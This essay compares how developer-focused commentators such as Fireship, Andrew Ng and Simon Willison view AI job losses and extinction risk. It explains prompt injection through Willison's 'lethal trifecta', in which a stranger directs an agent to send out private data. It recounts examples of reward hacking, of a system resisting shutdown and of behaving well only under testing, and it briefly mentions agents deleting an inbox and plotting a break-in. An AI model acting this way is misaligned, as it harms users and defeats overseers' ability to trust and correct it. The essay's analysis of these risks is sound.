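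By 2025 Fireship was joking about unemployment. In the description of a video on Google's developer conference, Fireship mentions "the next new coding agents to make you obsolete". Another, about a man who secretly held several remote jobs, begins more soberly, with the remark that the programming job market had been in "feast or famine" for several years. "The 'vibe coding' mind virus explained" (March 2025) covered the trend of letting AI write code from loose instructions. Its description includes a link labelled as a vibe coding failure.

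The fullest statement of Fireship's view is in its January 2026 video, "The unhinged world of tech in 2026". Wordspike reports these main points:

- Openings for developers have been scarce since companies cut back in 2023.
- AI tools are nowhere near replacing human engineers.
- The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software development jobs to grow by 15% through 2034.
- Bad AI-written code will create work for "code janitors", who clean it up.

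The 15% forecast is real, but it covers software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers over the decade from 2024. The Bureau counts "computer programmers" separately, as people who mostly write code to someone else's design, and expects their numbers to fall. The forecast also starts from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how coding agents that appeared in 2026 will affect jobs.

The claim about replacement is harder to check. Even a very high share of AI-written code would not refute it, because the total amount of code can change too. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code while the total grew tenfold, the engineers would still be writing as much as before and would have far more code to check.

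That extra checking is close to the work Fireship predicts code janitors will do. It might keep the whole team employed, or a few reviewers might replace most of their colleagues. The share of AI-written code could be the same in either case, so it doesn't measure jobs lost.

Enrolment in computing degrees doesn't measure employment either. It depends on what teenagers and their parents expect of the job market in about four years, and they may be reacting to the same news stories as everyone else. If they are too pessimistic, employers could end up short of graduates.

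Payroll records are a more direct measure. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of more experienced developers held up much better. AI may not explain the whole drop, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The data also end before the strongest coding agents arrived. Still, the data suggest that Fireship's reassurance applies more to senior engineers than to people looking for a first job, because total employment can grow while employers hire fewer beginners.

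Fireship was also less reassuring about other people's work. The January video reportedly counted middle managers and graphic designers among those already losing out to AI. Three months later, in the Mythos video, Fireship used the image generator Midjourney as an example of overblown fear, because people had said it would make human art obsolete and then stopped talking about it. But designers can keep losing commissions after people stop talking about the threat. Fireship sells programming courses and makes videos for programmers, so it knows more about their jobs and also has more reason to be optimistic about them.

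## How other commentators for developers treat the same questions

Many people who explain technology to programmers are sceptical about AI in some way, but they doubt different things. Four of them are useful to compare with Fireship. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who helped start Google Brain, runs online courses and writes letters in his newsletter, The Batch. Simon Willison is a programmer who blogs about language models. Carl Brown runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, and Theo Browne makes videos about web development under the name t3.gg.

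### Extinction and loss of control

Of the four, Ng has made the fullest case against extinction warnings. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, in *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He respected some of the signatories, so he promised to ask worried people how it might happen.

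Ng reported back that October in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. People had told him that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might wipe out humanity by accident, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he couldn't disprove them any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone.

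It was reasonable to ask for a mechanism, but a vague argument only justifies being unconvinced, and Ng went much further. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Anyone that confident needs a good reason to think something would prevent the catastrophe.

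In October 2026, Ng told an Economist podcast that AI gets safer with every problem people find, much as commercial flying did. He called the break-in at Hugging Face an engineering problem that developers need to solve, according to RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the Russian state broadcaster.

The comparison with flying works for failures that people survive and study. After a plane crash, investigators can find the fault and engineers can fix the other planes. Hugging Face also recovered from its break-in, which supports Ng. But people who fear extinction worry about a failure that nobody could correct. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's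 human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe, so his warning is hard to dismiss as habitual alarm. He and Ng disagree mainly about whether a serious failure would leave time for repairs.

Ng also distrusts many of the people giving the warnings, as Fireship does. He told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the industry was stoking fears of extinction for publicity and to shape regulation. But Constantin traces that month's warnings to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which seems unlikely to have been meant as publicity for the company. Ng gave better advice two years earlier in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. After listing the rewards for spreading fear, he conceded that any particular person's motives are hard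 to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

Willison has been more guarded. In August 2026 Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, discussed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Willison wrote that "you can see why people are taking that risk more seriously right now", and gave three reasons:

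- Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding agent.
- OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%.
- The Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture.

The cost saving is probably the best evidence of the three because it measures a result, whereas a large share of code can be routine. All three examples suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, but none involves a model escaping human control. Willison did not say in the post whether he thought extinction was likely, so the post does not place him on either side.

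### Harms that have already arrived

Willison has written much more about prompt injection. The attack works because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of words and can't reliably tell them apart. In August 2025 he posted a talk on what he calls the "lethal trifecta", which is when an agent can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. A stranger can tell such an agent to find the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents that theft.

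Fireship's first OpenClaw video didn't include this kind of guidance. Someone who knew about the trifecta could work out that connecting the tool to an email account is a bad idea because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send replies. The rule wouldn't have helped the user whose agent deleted her inbox, though, because no attacker was involved.

Willison's other complaints are often about how programmers treat each other. In posts from early 2026, Willison (2026) criticises people who submit AI-written code they haven't read, since they leave the real work to whoever reviews it. He also describes a dispute over chardet, a free Python library whose maintainer used Claude to rewrite it from scratch and released the result under a more permissive licence. The original author objected that the maintainer had no right to change the licence. Willison leaned towards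 the maintainer but found both sides credible. If agents can easily rewrite any free library, its author may lose control over how other people use the work.

Despite his remarks about science fiction, Ng accepts that AI poses several present dangers. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, March 2026) called AI-enabled warfare alarming, and in the Economist interview he supported strict laws against fake intimate images. He also took Claude Mythos seriously. In a letter in The Batch from around June 2026, he argued that better bug-finding will eventually favour defenders, who can repair what they find, but that attackers have an opening until then. He called this "a legitimate risk" and supported a White House order under which companies could voluntarily share their models with the government. Both Ng and Fireship doubted that Mythos could end the world, but Ng also considered what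 governments should do about it.

Ng is even more optimistic about jobs than Fireship. In May 2026 he wrote in The Batch (2026) that there would be no "jobpocalypse", citing strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3%. The national rate is weak evidence about programmers, who are a small part of the workforce, and neither figure accounts for the fall in employment among young developers. In The Batch (2025), in November 2025, Ng described an 18-year-old who feared that AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng assured him there would be plenty for decades.

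Brown is more interested in whether AI products do what people claim. In early 2026 he discussed hype and usefulness on a podcast with Quincy Larson of freeCodeCamp, a charity that teaches programming. freeCodeCamp's notes include dated links about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On 30 January Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the site and then defended his praise. A day later someone posted a redacted copy of his private information, taken from a security breach at Moltbook. By 2 February Fortune had quoted Karpathy calling the site "a dumpster fire".

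Brown's example is good because anyone can check the dates. It shows that a leading expert can get carried away and that an overhyped product can do real damage. Brown doesn't seem to think every claim about AI is false. The notes link to a report that Claude was good at finding security flaws, next to an older paper showing that language models were already useful for similar work, which suggests that he accepted the ability but doubted that it was new. It is unclear what he thinks about extinction.

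### Who has something to gain

Fireship's sponsors sell AI coding tools, but these commentators have financial interests too. According to the World Economic Forum's page *Andrew Ng*, Ng founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, chairs Coursera and LandingAI, and runs AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. He therefore benefits if people want to learn about AI and governments regulate it lightly. In 2023 he wrote that talk of extinction was putting school students off AI. His evidence came from students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio. The students may well have said so, but a few remarks passed on by an investor can't show how common the problem was.

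In 2025 OpenAI invited five developers, including Willison and Browne, to try GPT-5 before its release. Willison says that he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI asked the developers to spend a couple of paid hours with the models while a professional crew filmed them. In November 2025 he also mentioned using a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Early access is useful to anyone who publishes about new models, and a company can choose whom to invite next time, so commentators have a reason to be polite even if nobody asks them to be. Willison disclosed the arrangement, so his readers can take it into account. Browne's invitation suggests that OpenAI thought his audience was worth reaching, but it isn't evidence of what he thinks about AI risk, and his view on extinction is unclear.

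Brown has less obvious ties. freeCodeCamp says he has worked for more than 37 years and lists Amazon, IBM and Sun Microsystems among his past employers. But he also has an audience to keep. His YouTube channel is known for doubting AI, and its viewers might be disappointed if he became enthusiastic about it.

### How AI Explained covered the pause letter

Fireship and the YouTube channel AI Explained both covered the pause letter of March 2023, which allows a more direct comparison. AI Explained released its video, *'Pause Giant AI Experiments'*, less than 18 hours after the letter came out. The narrator says he has gone through all 18 documents the letter cites. He mentions Musk at the start as one of the names in the headlines, then moves on to the research. Fireship mentioned only Musk in the label for its video.

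The narrator of AI Explained uses an experiment from the cited research to show how a system could go wrong without anyone intending it. An AI system had to grab a ball with a claw, and human supervisors rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if the claw had grabbed the ball. The narrator points out that the system didn't mean to deceive anyone and was only maximising its reward.

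He then explains why a system might resist being turned off. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running, because it can't fetch anything once it's off. Another paper compares future AI to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only when someone was monitoring them. If a system behaves well only during tests, passing them proves little. A viewer can examine these arguments without knowing who signed the letter.

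The video is weaker on the case against a pause. It quotes one critic, Dustin Tran of Google, who called the proposal "logistically impossible", but doesn't explore how rivals could agree to stop or who would benefit. Fireship's 2026 video about Anthropic apparently dealt with those problems.

AI Explained also repeated mistakes from its sources, despite having read them. The narrator repeats a claim that AlphaFold discovered new chemical weapons, but AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and a different model proposed the toxic molecules. He also includes a clip about a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The speakers in the clip compare this to boarding a plane after half its engineers have warned that it might crash. But aircraft engineers can inspect a finished plane and study past crashes, while the researchers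 were guessing about systems nobody had built.

### Three positions people call sceptical

People use "AI sceptic" for someone who thinks extinction is implausible, that AI is overhyped, or that other harms are more urgent, but a person can hold one of these views without the others. The table also includes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who states the third clearly.

| | Extinction is implausible | AI is overhyped | Other harms are more urgent |
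|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Yes | No, except for predictions of takeover and mass unemployment | Yes |
| Newport | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Willison | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Brown | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Browne | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport calls the break-in at Hugging Face a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He thinks such harm is serious and entirely avoidable. Newport and Ng agree about extinction, but their agreement can't depend on either one's theory of AI companies' motives, because those theories are nearly opposite. Ng suspects the companies of spreading fears for profit, while Newport has come to think that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

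Willison doesn't think AI is overhyped in general. By October 2025 he was using coding agents for large pieces of work on his main projects, and in January 2026 he called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, "an inflection point" (Willison, 2026). It is harder to tell how he ranks the dangers. He writes mostly about present harms, but people usually write about what they know, and a security specialist can work on prompt injection every day and still think extinction matters more.

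Some developers who write about AI aren't sceptics in any of these ways. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes its author's move from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. The software engineer Sean Goedecke is "conflicted about AI risk". He thinks the behaviour of current agents vindicates many of the doomers' early worries. But he also thinks today's models are much more human-like than the alien minds in the doomers' stories, and the whole idea seems to him "too silly to credit". His point about human-like models is worth debating, but seeming silly is weaker evidence, since hundreds of AI agents using a secret message board to plan a break-in would have sounded silly in 2023.
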